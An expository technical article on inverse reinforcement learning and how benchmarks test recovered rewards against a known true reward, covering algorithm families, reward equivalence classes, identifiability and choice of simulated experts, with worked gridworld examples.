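# Benchmarking inverse reinforcement learning: how recovered rewards are tested against a known true reward

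## What inverse reinforcement learning does and how a known-reward test works

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from the behaviour of an agent that pursues it. A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each situation or action. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with this function and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng published foundational algorithms for it in 2000. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes early uses, including teaching a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres from an expert pilot's flights and predicting taxi drivers' routes.

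Inverse reinforcement learning is useful mainly because people often find a task easier to perform than to specify. Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that even fitting a peg into a hole from camera images has a non-trivial reward function. A reward also transfers to a changed environment better than a set of learned actions does. If a wall moves, the old route fails, but the goal stays the same.

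All this depends on the algorithm returning the right reward, but when the expert is human, nobody knows the true reward to check against. Researchers who want to compare IRL algorithms therefore build artificial tasks with a reward they choose, hide that reward from the algorithm, and test the recovered reward against it.

### The Markov decision process

Most IRL work describes the expert's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the dynamics (the probability of each next state given the current state and action), a distribution over starting states, a reward function and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

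One simple example is a gridworld with three cells, A, B and C, in a row. The states are the cells, the actions are left and right, and an agent that walks into a wall stays where it is. The designer sets the reward to 1 for every time step the agent spends in C and 0 elsewhere. The discount factor is 0.9, so each step of delay reduces a reward's value by a tenth.

A policy is a rule, such as "always go right", that gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of a trajectory is the discounted sum of the rewards along it, and the return of a policy is the expected value of that sum. The value function gives the expected return from each state. Under "always go right", an agent in C has a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. An agent in B gets nothing now and reaches C one step later, so B has a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9. Similarly, A has a value of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. A policy is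 optimal when no other policy has a higher return, and here going right everywhere is optimal.

### The inverse problem

Now take the reward away. An observer sees an expert that always goes right, knows the dynamics and the discount, and has to fill in three numbers, r(A), r(B) and r(C). If the expert is optimal, then in every cell the step to the right must lead somewhere at least as valuable as the step to the left. Writing out the values turns this into three inequalities:

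- r(A) ≤ 0.1 r(B) + 0.9 r(C)
- r(A) + 0.9 r(B) ≤ 1.9 r(C)
- r(B) ≤ r(C)

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker, 2025) writes the same condition for any finite MDP with a reward on states as (P* − Pₐ)(I − γP*)⁻¹ r ≥ 0 for every alternative action a. P* is the matrix of transition probabilities under the expert's actions, Pₐ is the matrix under action a, and (I − γP*)⁻¹ turns the rewards r into values.

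The true reward (0, 0, 1) passes, but so do (0, 0.5, 1), (−1, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0). The all-zero reward passes because any constant reward gives every policy the same return, which makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. According to *Towards Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), strict inequalities hold exactly when the expert's policy is the only optimal one. Requiring them would rule out constant rewards but still leave infinitely many candidates, so the problem is ill-posed.

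Gleave and Toyer separate the harmless part of this ambiguity from the rest. Multiplying a reward by a positive number never changes the optimal policies, and neither does potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for some function Φ of the state. Other differences between rewards change the optimal policy, though perhaps only in states the expert never visited.

### How the algorithm families choose a reward

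Many rewards are consistent with the same demonstrations, so every IRL algorithm needs a further criterion for choosing among them. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell put the inequalities into a linear programme that finds the reward that best separates the expert's policy from its rivals. The programme maximises the sum, over all states, of the margin by which the expert's action beats the next-best one, minus λ times the sum of the absolute rewards. This penalty favours rewards that are zero in most states, and a bound on the size of each reward keeps the margin from growing without limit. Zhu and colleagues show that the problem is convex, so a standard solver finds the global optimum, and that above a critical λ the recovered reward is zero in every state.

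In the three-cell world, the total margin is 3.8 r(C) − 1.8 r(B) − 2 r(A). With rewards bounded between −1 and 1, a λ of zero yields (−1, −1, 1), any λ between 2 and 3.8 yields the true reward (0, 0, 1), and a larger λ yields all zeros. The exact recovery in the middle range depends heavily on which true reward the designer chose. If the designer had chosen (0, 0.5, 1), the expert would still have gone right everywhere, and the programme, given the same input, would still have returned (0, 0, 1). The approach remains in use. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a version in which the expert's action must beat each alternative by one unit, with a slack variable for violations, so an all-zero reward violates every one of those constraints by one unit.

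Maximum entropy IRL starts with features, which are numerical descriptions of states and actions such as speed or distance to an obstacle, and usually treats the reward as a weighted sum of them. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had used the fact that under such a reward, a policy with the same expected feature totals as the expert earns the same return, whatever the true weights are. Many policies can match those totals. In 2008, Brian Ziebart and colleagues chose among them using the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the distribution that assumes least beyond the data. In their model, the probability of a trajectory grows with the exponential of its return, and the algorithm finds the weights that make the demonstrations most likely. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*,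 found that the published algorithms, and most of the code based on them, only approximate the quantities needed for this fit, and that computing them exactly improved the recovered rewards. Two benchmark entries labelled "MaxEnt" may therefore compute the fit differently, even with the same settings.

The 2008 model has a weakness when the dynamics are random. Gleave and Toyer illustrate it with an agent that can take a long, safe path to a goal or a shortcut that sometimes ends badly. The model gives high probability to any trajectory with a high return, lucky shortcuts included, as though the agent could choose its luck, and the resulting policy seeks risk. Maximum causal entropy IRL counts only the randomness in the agent's own choices, given what the agent knows at the time. The algorithm runs in a loop:

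1. Guess the reward weights.
2. Compute a "soft" optimal policy, in which the value of a state is V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), where Q(s, a) is the reward for an action plus the discounted value of what follows, and the probability of an action is exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).
3. Compare the feature totals of this policy with those of the expert, move the weights in the direction of the difference, and repeat until the totals agree.

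An all-zero reward produces a policy that picks actions at random, which cannot match an expert who keeps going right. *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that the maximum entropy and maximum causal entropy models are the same when the dynamics are deterministic. Gleave and Toyer called the causal version the most popular formulation of IRL, and *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) extends it to very large populations of interacting agents.

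Bayesian IRL produces a probability distribution over reward functions rather than a single reward. Ramachandran and Amir introduced it in 2007 as a way to combine prior knowledge with evidence from the expert's actions. The likelihood of an action in a state is proportional to exp(Q*(s, a)/β), where Q* is the value of the action under the candidate reward and β sets how erratic the expert is. Suppose the expert in the three-cell world goes right once in each cell. The all-zero reward gives that record a probability of one in eight, while the reward (0, 0, 1), with β = 1, gives it about 0.42, so three steps already provide some evidence against the all-zero reward. The method is computationally demanding because the MDP must be solved again for each candidate reward, and Gleave and Toyer observe that as of 2022 researchers had demonstrated it only in relatively simple environments. Benchmark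 designers must also choose whether to score the whole distribution or a summary such as its mean.

Adversarial IRL (AIRL) does not require exact planning or known dynamics. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) trains two models against each other. A generator policy π acts in the environment, and a discriminator estimates the probability that a transition came from the expert as D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)), where f is a learned function. After each discriminator update, the policy trains on the reward log D − log(1 − D) and becomes harder to tell from the expert. The function f is split into g(s, a) + γh(s') − h(s), so that h can absorb potential shaping and leave g as the recovered reward. AIRL thus chooses among rewards by restricting their form. If g may depend only on the state, the true reward also depends only on the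 state, and the dynamics are deterministic and sufficiently connected, then g equals the true reward plus a constant at the optimum. In a test on randomly generated MDPs with 16 states and four actions, the state-only version recovered the true reward. A version that could also use the action recovered the advantage, a shaped quantity that measures how much better an action is than the expert's usual choice in that state.

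Comparisons of these algorithms usually include methods that return no reusable reward. Behavioural cloning fits a policy to the expert's state-action pairs by supervised learning and never represents a reward. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) has a discriminator much like AIRL's but without the special form. Fu and colleagues explain that this discriminator cannot serve as a reward because, once training has succeeded, it outputs 0.5 for every state and action and so ranks none above another. These methods are useful baselines because they show how high a policy score an algorithm can reach without learning what the expert wants.

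The AIRL experiments suggest that a recovered reward is useful almost entirely for retraining when conditions change. With 50 demonstrations of a simulated four-legged "ant", GAIL scored 1,359 and AIRL 1,239, against 1,538 for the expert. AIRL did better only when Fu and colleagues disabled two of the ant's legs. GAIL's policy then scored −59, while a new policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward scored 130 and one trained on the true reward scored 316. The comparison was uneven because GAIL's policy was not retrained on the disabled ant, but allowing retraining is the purpose of recovering a reward.

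### The known-reward test

The experiments on the ant follow a procedure that most IRL benchmarks share.

1. Write down an MDP and its reward function. This is the true reward.
2. Produce an expert, either by solving the MDP exactly or by training a policy on the true reward.
3. Let the expert act and record the states and actions.
4. Hide the reward. The algorithm receives the demonstrations and whatever else the rules allow, such as the dynamics, a list of features or a simulator to practise in.
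5. Run the algorithm and collect the recovered reward.
6. Score the output against the true reward.

Studies differ in what they give the algorithm. Fu and colleagues trained their expert with a standard policy-optimisation method and gave the algorithm sampled trajectories. Zhu and colleagues gave theirs the complete optimal policy for a gridworld of 16 by 16 cells. This skips the third step and avoids the problem of unvisited states entirely.

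When the true reward is known, researchers can use it to measure how much worse the learned behaviour is than the expert's. Arora and Doshi recommend inverse learning error, which is the size of the difference between the value functions of the expert's policy and the policy learned from the recovered reward, both computed under the true reward. The error is zero when the two policies differ but are equally good, whereas a simple count of mismatched actions would treat this as a failure. It also reflects the effect of a single wrong action at a critical state, which would barely change the count. Without the true reward, neither value function can be computed. Researchers can then only hold back some demonstrations and check whether the learned policy predicts them, which tests only the behaviour.

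Nobody can write down the reward behind a person's driving, so a known-reward benchmark cannot establish that an algorithm has recovered it. People also act differently from the usual simulated expert. They often deviate from optimal behaviour in complex tasks, as Gleave and Toyer note, and they may pursue several goals in turn. Zhu and colleagues warn that if the recorded behaviour reflects conflicting subgoals, the Ng and Russell programme is likely to return its trivial solution, a reward of zero everywhere. They propose fitting a separate reward to each stretch of behaviour. This matters in practice because psychologists and neuroscientists have begun to use IRL to estimate what motivates animal and human subjects, and to design further experiments based on those estimates. A high score with a simulated expert is evidence that an algorithm can recover rewards from experts who behave like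 the simulated one, but extending that claim to people requires a separate argument about how people choose.

The final step uses a policy score, a reward score, or both. A policy score measures behaviour. It may count matching actions or use the rollout method, which trains a policy on the recovered reward and measures its return under the true one. A reward score measures the similarity or distance between the two reward functions. Zhu and colleagues reported one of each for their gridworld. The cosine similarity between the true and recovered rewards was 0.85, where a random reward would score around 0, and the two optimal policies agreed in 94% of the cells, differing in about 15 of 256. The two kinds of score can disagree because very different rewards can produce the same policy, which is why Abbeel and Ng could promise near-expert performance without recovering the expert's reward.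 They can also disagree because two rewards that differ in only a few states can produce very different policies.

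## Deciding which differences from the true reward count as errors

A recovered reward almost never matches the true reward exactly, so a benchmark's designer has to decide which differences count as errors. Some differences cannot affect any choice between policies. Others matter only when the agent is choosing between bad policies, or only when the environment changes. Penalising harmless differences lowers the scores of successful algorithms, but ignoring too many differences means accepting rewards that will fail later.

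Comparing reward values directly is a poor way to identify errors, as a world with two states illustrates. From either state, the agent chooses which state to land in next. The discount factor γ is 0.5, and the true reward is 1 for landing in state 2 and 0 for landing in state 1. The moves 1→1, 1→2, 2→1 and 2→2 have rewards 0, 1, 0 and 1. Suppose an algorithm returns 0, 3, −4 and −1 instead. This recovered reward ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, even though staying in state 2, which is the best policy, now earns −1 per step and staying in state 1 earns 0.

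### Changes that preserve the policy ordering

The odd-looking reward is the true reward after potential shaping with Φ(1) = 0 and Φ(2) = 4. Shaping adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to each move, which equals 0 for 1→1, 2 for 1→2, −4 for 2→1 and −2 for 2→2.

These additions cancel along a trajectory. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), the second adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) after discounting, and so on. Each positive term meets its negative one step later, and discounting shrinks the last term towards zero, so only −Φ(s₀) survives. Every policy loses the potential of the starting state, which no policy can influence. The returns of the four deterministic policies follow this pattern:

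| Policy | True reward, from state 1 | True reward, from state 2 | Shaped reward, from state 1 | Shaped reward, from state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always go to 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Switch state every step | 1.33 | 0.67 | 1.33 | −3.33 |
| Stay in the current state | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Always go to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 |

Returns from state 1 do not change, and every return from state 2 falls by 4. An agent in state 2 now loses reward by staying there, but it loses 4 at once by leaving, and the best return it can then get from state 1 does not make up for that loss.

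Positive scaling multiplies the reward by a constant greater than zero. This multiplies every return by the same constant and leaves the ordering alone.

The remaining harmless change is S'-redistribution, which *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) introduced for rewards that depend on the next state as well as the current state and action. It moves reward between the possible next states without changing the expected reward for any state and action. Suppose the agent in the two-state world can slip, so that when it aims for state 2 it gets there 80% of the time and lands in state 1 otherwise. Under the true reward, this action earns 0.8 on average. A reward of −1 for reaching state 2 and 8 for landing in state 1 also averages 0.8. A policy's return depends on the reward only through such averages,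 so the new reward ranks policies the same way even though it penalizes reaching state 2. It can also differ from the true reward in any way on transitions that never happen. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that S'-redistribution leaves every policy's return unchanged, whereas shaping shifts all returns by the same constant.

Skalse and Abate (2022) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the only harmless changes to a reward, meaning those that preserve its ordering of all policies, are potential shaping, S'-redistribution and positive scaling, in any combination. The result holds for fixed dynamics and a fixed discount, when there are finitely many states and actions and every state is reachable.

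The proof describes each policy by its occupancy measure, which lists the expected discounted number of times the policy takes each action in each state. A policy's return is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the corresponding expected reward, so it is a linear function of the occupancy measure. Skalse and Abate showed that the occupancy measures of policies that give every action some probability fill an open region of a space with |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. A small step in any direction within this region leads to another policy, so two linear functions that rank all its points identically must be positive multiples of each other, apart from a constant. After rescaling, the difference between the two rewards therefore gives every policy the same return. Such differences have |S| degrees of freedom, and potential shaping,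 with one free number per state, accounts for all of them. Any remaining difference must leave the expected rewards unchanged, so it is an S'-redistribution.

In the two-state world without slipping, the reward consists of four numbers. Shaping can change two degrees of freedom and scaling one more without changing the ordering of policies, so the ordering depends on a single remaining quantity. Comparing the four numbers directly therefore mostly measures differences that do not affect the ordering. The Euclidean distance between the true reward and its shaped version is 4.9, while the distance between the true reward and its negative, which reverses the ordering of all policies, is only 2.8. EPIC, a distance designed to ignore shaping and scale, is zero between the true reward and its shaped version.

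### Three standards a benchmark can set

The most lenient standard requires only that the two rewards have the same optimal policies in the environment where the algorithm learned. Skalse and colleagues describe all the changes to the reward that this permits. Each state s can have any number ψ(s) as its new value. For every optimal action, the immediate reward plus the discounted ψ of the next state must equal ψ(s). For every other action, that sum must be less than ψ(s), by any amount.

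In the two-state world, ψ(1) = 4 and ψ(2) = 6 permit the rewards 1, 1, 0 and 3. Going to state 2 is still optimal everywhere. But always going to state 1 now has a higher return than switching state every step (2 versus 1.33 from state 1, and 1 versus 0.67 from state 2), whereas under the true reward switching is better from both states. This mistake has no effect if the agent finds the optimal policy. Reinforcement learning often doesn't find it, so Skalse and colleagues suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the ordering of all policies. The theorem above describes exactly which differences this stricter standard allows.

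A benchmark can also require the same optimal policies under any dynamics. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) show how this standard differs from the lenient one, using two rewards, Path and Cliff, on a three-by-three grid. When every move succeeds, the two rewards have the same optimal policy, so someone using the rollout method could wrongly conclude that they are equivalent. When the agent is likely to slip, the optimal policies differ. Under Cliff, the agent should then leave the middle row and walk along the top, accepting a penalty of 1 to avoid the risk of falling into a cell with a penalty of 4. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1.

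Potential shaping and positive scaling meet this strictest standard, because the shaping terms cancel along a trajectory however the agent moves between states. Gleave and colleagues therefore define two rewards as equivalent when they differ only in these ways. They cite a 1999 result by Ng, Harada and Russell that any other added term will, for some reward and some dynamics, change which policies are optimal. Other differences can still be harmless for particular rewards. Skalse and Abate give an example in which only one action in one state earns a reward. One reward function gives 1 if the agent stays in that state and 0.5 if it moves to a second state, and the other swaps the two amounts. Shaping and scaling cannot turn one function into the other, but under both, whatever the dynamics, policies that take the action more do better. A definition based on shaping and scaling will therefore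 occasionally count a harmless difference as an error.

S'-redistribution can become harmful when the dynamics change. If the slipping stops, the reward that gave −1 for a hit and 8 for a miss gives −1 every time the agent aims at state 2, so an agent trained on it will head for state 1. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that, for any true reward and any target values for the states and actions whose dynamics have changed, some S'-redistribution of the true reward is harmless in the old environment but has exactly those values as its expected rewards in the new one. An algorithm whose data cannot rule out S'-redistribution therefore offers no guarantee about those states and actions.

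Restricting rewards to states and actions removes S'-redistribution, but shaping can still change the optimal policy when the dynamics change. The shaping term becomes γE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s), where the expectation is over the old dynamics. Under new dynamics the expected value of Φ(s') is different, so the terms no longer cancel.

The discount factor causes the same problem and is easier to overlook. When a new agent trains on the shaped two-state reward with γ = 0.9 instead of 0.5, staying in state 2 gives a total reward of −10, leaving it gives −4, and staying in state 1 gives 0. The optimal policy becomes "always go to 1", the worst policy under the true reward. Skalse and Abate found this sensitivity surprising, since researchers usually choose the discount somewhat arbitrarily. A benchmark that retrains a policy with a different discount from the one the algorithm used may report a failure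 caused by that change. Changing the starting states is safer. None of the three harmless transformations depends on them, so two rewards that order all policies identically still do so wherever the agent starts.

### What each kind of expert leaves undetermined

The fair standard depends on what the demonstrations could have revealed. Skalse and colleagues make this precise with invariance partitions. The invariance partition of a quantity computed from a reward, such as the expert's policy, groups together all rewards that yield the same result. With unlimited demonstrations, an algorithm can find the group that contains the true reward, but the data provide no evidence for one member of that group over another.

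The intended use of the reward also partitions the possible rewards into groups. If the use is computing optimal policies, each group contains the rewards that share the same optimal policies. The demonstrations are sufficient for that use if every group in the expert's partition fits inside a single group in the use's partition.

Three models of the expert dominate IRL: the optimal expert and two noisy ones, the Boltzmann-rational expert assumed in Bayesian IRL and the maximum causal entropy expert. Combining the partitions with Skalse and Abate's theorem gives the following picture for an algorithm that knows the expert's complete policy and assumes the correct model:

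| Expert | Differences left undetermined | Same optimal policies here? | Same policy ordering here? | Same optimal policies under any dynamics? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal, taking every optimal action | Anything that keeps the optimal actions optimal | Yes | No | No |
| Boltzmann-rational | Potential shaping, S'-redistribution | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximum causal entropy | Potential shaping, S'-redistribution | Yes | Yes | No |

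The noisy experts are more informative because they make fewer mistakes when the difference in reward is larger. In the two-state world without slipping, going to state 2 is worth 1 more than going to state 1. A Boltzmann-rational expert with a noise parameter of 1 goes to state 2 about 73% of the time, and about 88% of the time if the designer doubles the reward. An optimal expert goes to state 2 every time in both cases. The frequencies determine even the scale of the reward, provided the algorithm knows how noisy the expert is, since a larger reward and a less noisy expert have the same effect on behaviour. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) concludes that any method based on either noisy model will learn a reward with the true policy ordering, as long as the model is correct.

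Sampled trajectories contain slightly less information than the policy itself. The noisy experts try every action, so their trajectories eventually cover every reachable state, and only the rewards of unreachable transitions remain undetermined. An optimal expert, however, may never enter large parts of the environment. If it starts in state 2 of the two-state world, it stays there, and its trajectories contain no evidence about what it would do in state 1. The recovered reward in unvisited states is almost unconstrained, except that it must not make going there better than what the expert did.

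The choice of expert therefore limits what a benchmark score can measure. If the demonstrations come from an optimal expert and the score depends on the full policy ordering, no algorithm can achieve a perfect score from the data alone. The ranking of algorithms will then largely reflect whether the designer's reward happens to match each algorithm's built-in biases, as it did for Ng and Russell's linear programme in the three-cell world. Every entry in the table's last column is "no", so demonstrations in one environment cannot guarantee success on a transfer test under any of the three models.

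### When the reward can be identified

An algorithm can meet a stricter standard if the benchmark gives it more information. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much is missing for maximum causal entropy experts and rewards that depend on the state and action. Let π be the expert's policy, λ the weight on entropy, and v any function that assigns a number to each state. Exactly one reward then has π as its optimal policy and v as its soft value function:

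r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) − γ E[v(s')] + v(s)

The policy does not restrict v, so each choice of v gives one consistent reward. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk unknowns. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent values, because the action probabilities in each state must add up to one. This leaves n unknowns, which matches the n entries of v.

In the two-state world with λ = 1, this expert also goes to state 2 about 73% of the time. It behaves identically under three rewards, each given by a different choice of v. Setting v to 2.63 in both states gives the true reward. Lowering v(2) by 4 from there gives the shaped reward 0, 3, −4 and −1, and setting v to zero everywhere gives the true reward minus 1.31.

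Observing the same expert under a second discount factor can remove most of this ambiguity. The shaped reward and the true reward lead to the same behaviour at γ = 0.5 but opposite preferences at γ = 0.9, so observing the expert at both rules out the shaped reward. Cao and colleagues proved that two distinct discount factors, or two sufficiently different sets of dynamics, can determine the reward up to an added constant.

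"Sufficiently different" has an exact meaning, which *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) expresses in terms of shaping. Identification fails if one potential in the first environment and another in the second produce the same shaped reward, unless the potentials are trivial. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) discusses the same requirement as a "value-distinguishing" assumption. In the two-state world, two different discounts are enough, because γ₁Φ(s') − Φ(s) can equal γ₂Ψ(s') − Ψ(s) for all four moves only if Φ and Ψ are both constant. A second environment in which the agent has almost the same choices may add very little. Benchmark designers know the dynamics, so they can check the condition before generating any demonstrations.

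A deadline can make the reward identifiable, as a second environment can. Cao and colleagues gave necessary and sufficient conditions for identifying a reward that stays the same over time in a task of fixed length, generalising results from a 2021 study by Kim, Garg, Shiragur and Ermon. On the last step, the expert has no future to consider, so its action probabilities reveal how the immediate rewards for the actions in each state compare. One step earlier, the probabilities also depend on the value of the state the expert reaches next. In the two-state world, the last two steps determine all four rewards up to a constant.

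Another option is to restrict the form of the reward, as state-only AIRL does. The two-state reward depends only on where the agent lands. An algorithm restricted to rewards of this form can reject 0, 3, −4 and −1 immediately, because they assign different amounts to the two moves into state 2. The restriction helps only if the true reward satisfies it. A benchmark whose true rewards all depend on the state alone will favour algorithms that assume this, so measuring how much the assumption contributes requires some tasks that violate it.

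### Returning every feasible reward

An algorithm can also return the whole set of rewards under which the expert is optimal, known as the feasible reward set, instead of a single reward. In *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024) argue for this on the grounds that finding one feasible reward is trivial, since the all-zero reward always qualifies.

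For tasks of fixed length, a formula generates the set of feasible rewards from a value V for every state at every step and a non-negative penalty A for every action. The reward for an action is the value of the current state, minus the expected value of the next state, minus the penalty if the expert never takes that action. Every choice of V and A produces a feasible reward, and these choices cover all feasible rewards between −1 and 1. The logic is the same as for the numbers ψ(s) above, with A as the amount by which an action falls short.

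An estimated set of rewards needs its own definition of error. Several earlier papers used the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from a member of either set to the nearest member of the other. Zhao and colleagues instead compare the rewards that the true and estimated formulas produce from the same V and A. For each pair, they average the difference in value over the states that a fixed policy visits at each step, and take the largest of these averages. The error is the largest result over all the choices of V and A under consideration. It is always at least as large as the Hausdorff distance built on the same comparison, and it can be larger. Measuring the difference in value would be a poor way to compare two individual rewards, because it counts potential shaping as an error. For example, the shaped two-state reward changes every value in state 2 by 4. This does little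 harm here because each comparison holds V fixed.

This calculation doesn't use the designer's reward. The correct set depends only on the expert's policy and the dynamics, so an algorithm that estimates both perfectly has an error of zero, even if the set contains many rewards that would lead to bad behavior in other environments. The error measures how well the algorithm extracted the information in the demonstrations, not how much information they contained.

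The size of the set matters more when no demonstrator is optimal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) gives each demonstrator a declared bound ε on its suboptimality, the return it loses compared with the best policy. A reward is feasible for a demonstrator if this loss, measured under that reward, is at most ε. The algorithm keeps only the rewards that are feasible for every demonstrator. To make the bounds comparable, the paper requires rewards to be non-negative and add up to one, and it normalises occupancy measures in the same way.

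Each new demonstrator either shrinks the set or leaves it unchanged. Kim and colleagues prove that the set shrinks when the new demonstrator's ε is smaller than the share of discounted time it spends on state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators never visited, divided by the number of pairs they did visit. If earlier demonstrators covered 100 pairs and a new one spends a fifth of its discounted time on other pairs, the set is guaranteed to shrink if the new one's ε is below 0.002. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the threshold is small partly because all the rewards must add up to one.

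Kim and colleagues measure error by what they call Gap, the largest loss that the policy optimal under the true reward suffers under any reward in the set. A Gap of zero means that every remaining reward makes this policy optimal. They prove two upper bounds on Gap. The first is small when some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to optimal behaviour and the demonstrators' declared bounds are tight. The second needs no near-optimal demonstrator, provided that each seriously wrong reward would make at least one demonstrator look worse than its declared bound allows.

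Kim and colleagues tested both situations on a deterministic 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, using 100 trajectories from each demonstrator and averaging over 20 random maps. From each set, they chose the reward that most favoured the demonstrators over a baseline policy, then measured the loss of the truly optimal policy under that reward. When each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, the loss fell from 0.428 with one demonstrator to 0.002 with 20, while the loss for a maximum entropy baseline fell from 0.594 to 0.330. When each demonstrator knew only one portal, different from the others', so that nobody demonstrated the full solution, the loss still fell from 0.389 to 0.043, while the loss for the maximum entropy baseline fell only from 0.564 to 0.550.

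Neither Gap nor the loss in the experiment penalises a constant reward, because the right policy loses nothing under it. Such a reward also belongs to every feasible set that the method can produce. Kim and colleagues recognise that such degenerate rewards are a problem, and their selection rule excludes rewards that value the demonstrators and the baseline equally. To catch a constant reward through scoring, a benchmark must also run the rollout method, which checks the opposite direction. A designer who knows the true reward can calculate the bounds ε exactly, but someone working with human demonstrators usually has to guess them, and Kim and colleagues suggest treating them as settings to tune.

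## Producing the expert demonstrations

A benchmark designer who simulates the expert knows how far it falls short of the best policy, but must choose what kind of mistakes it makes. That choice can change which algorithm performs best, because every IRL algorithm assumes a behavioural model, which is a rule linking an expert's reward to its behaviour.

### Choosing an expert

The simplest expert is exactly optimal. In a small MDP, the designer computes the optimal action values Q*(s, a), and the expert takes the action with the highest value. This expert has no noise level to set, and its return is an upper limit for policy scores. However, its behaviour doesn't show how strongly it prefers one action to another, and the designer needs a rule for ties. On an open grid with the goal up and to the right, going up and going right may be equally good. If the expert always goes up first, an algorithm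 may infer that going right is suboptimal. Skalse and Abate proved that an optimal expert's policy determines the full set of optimal policies only if the expert takes every optimal action some of the time, so the designer should break ties at random.

A Boltzmann-rational expert takes each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ*(s, a)), where the inverse temperature β is the reciprocal of the noise parameter in the Bayesian likelihood above. At β = 0 the expert acts at random, and as β grows it approaches optimality. A single number thus controls the quality of the demonstrations, and mistakes that lose more value are less frequent. However, Q* is computed for optimal play from the next step onwards, so the expert chooses each action as if it will make no further mistakes. Its mistakes are also independent from one step to the next, whereas a person who misunderstands a task tends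 to repeat the same mistake.

A maximum causal entropy expert allows for its own future randomness and favors keeping its options open. The same soft value calculation can produce the expert and fit the reward. Sharing the code saves work but can hide a bug, because an error in it affects both the expert and the fitted reward.

In large environments, the designer usually has to train the expert by reinforcement learning, as Fu and colleagues did for the ant. Its policy may be poor in states that training rarely reached, and no formula relates its mistakes to the reward. If the training method adds a bonus for randomness, as many do, the policy will roughly resemble that of a maximum causal entropy expert. The benchmark should report the expert's return, since a weak expert can make a good algorithm look bad.

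Finally, the designer can ask people to pursue a stated objective, such as the score in a game. This captures real human mistakes, but the score is the true reward only if the players don't also care about other things, such as finishing quickly. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, used simulated people for this reason. Researchers cannot choose which biases a volunteer has, and asking volunteers to report their rewards adds another inference that could be wrong. A volunteer's discount factor is also unknown, and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* notes that published estimates of human discount rates vary widely. It also cites Orsini and colleagues (2021), who found detectable differences between human data and data from the standard simulated experts.

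### When the expert matches the algorithm

If the demonstrations come from a Boltzmann expert, an algorithm that assumes a Boltzmann expert with the same β only has to invert the formula the designer used to generate them. The test then measures inversion under ideal conditions, and an algorithm that assumes a different expert model starts at a disadvantage that may have nothing to do with how it would handle a real expert.

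A small example shows how large this effect can be. An agent chooses between action X, which earns 1 and ends the task, and action Y, which earns 0 and leads to a junction with four exits. Each exit earns 0 and ends the task. The discount factor is 0.9, and X is better than Y by 1. A Boltzmann expert with β = 1 takes X 73% of the time. A maximum causal entropy expert with an entropy weight of 1 takes it only 44% of the time, because the four exits give the junction a soft value of log 4 ≈ 1.39, which makes Y worth 0.9 × 1.39 ≈ 1.25. With unlimited demonstrations, two learners would infer the following values for the advantage of X over Y:

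| Expert | Learner assuming Boltzmann | Learner assuming maximum causal entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | 1 | 2.25 |
| Maximum causal entropy | −0.25 | 1 |

Each learner is exactly right when the demonstrations come from the expert it assumes. When they come from the other expert, the Boltzmann learner recommends the wrong action, and the maximum causal entropy learner estimates more than twice the true difference. A benchmark with only one of these experts would clearly favor the learner that assumes it. Designers can reduce this problem by running every algorithm on several experts, including one that none of the algorithms assumes.

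### Which wrong assumptions are harmless

A wrong temperature does the least damage. If two actions both end the task and their values differ by 1, an expert with β = 5 picks the better one with probability 1/(1 + e⁻⁵), or 99.3% of the time. From this frequency, a learner that assumes β = 1 infers a value difference of log(0.9933/0.0067) = 5. It identifies the better action and gets only the scale of the difference wrong, by a factor of five.

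This also holds for longer tasks, since an expert with β = 5 and reward R behaves exactly like one with β = 1 and reward 5R. Skalse and Abate proved that a Boltzmann learner with the wrong β and a maximum causal entropy learner with the wrong entropy weight both still recover the true policy ordering.

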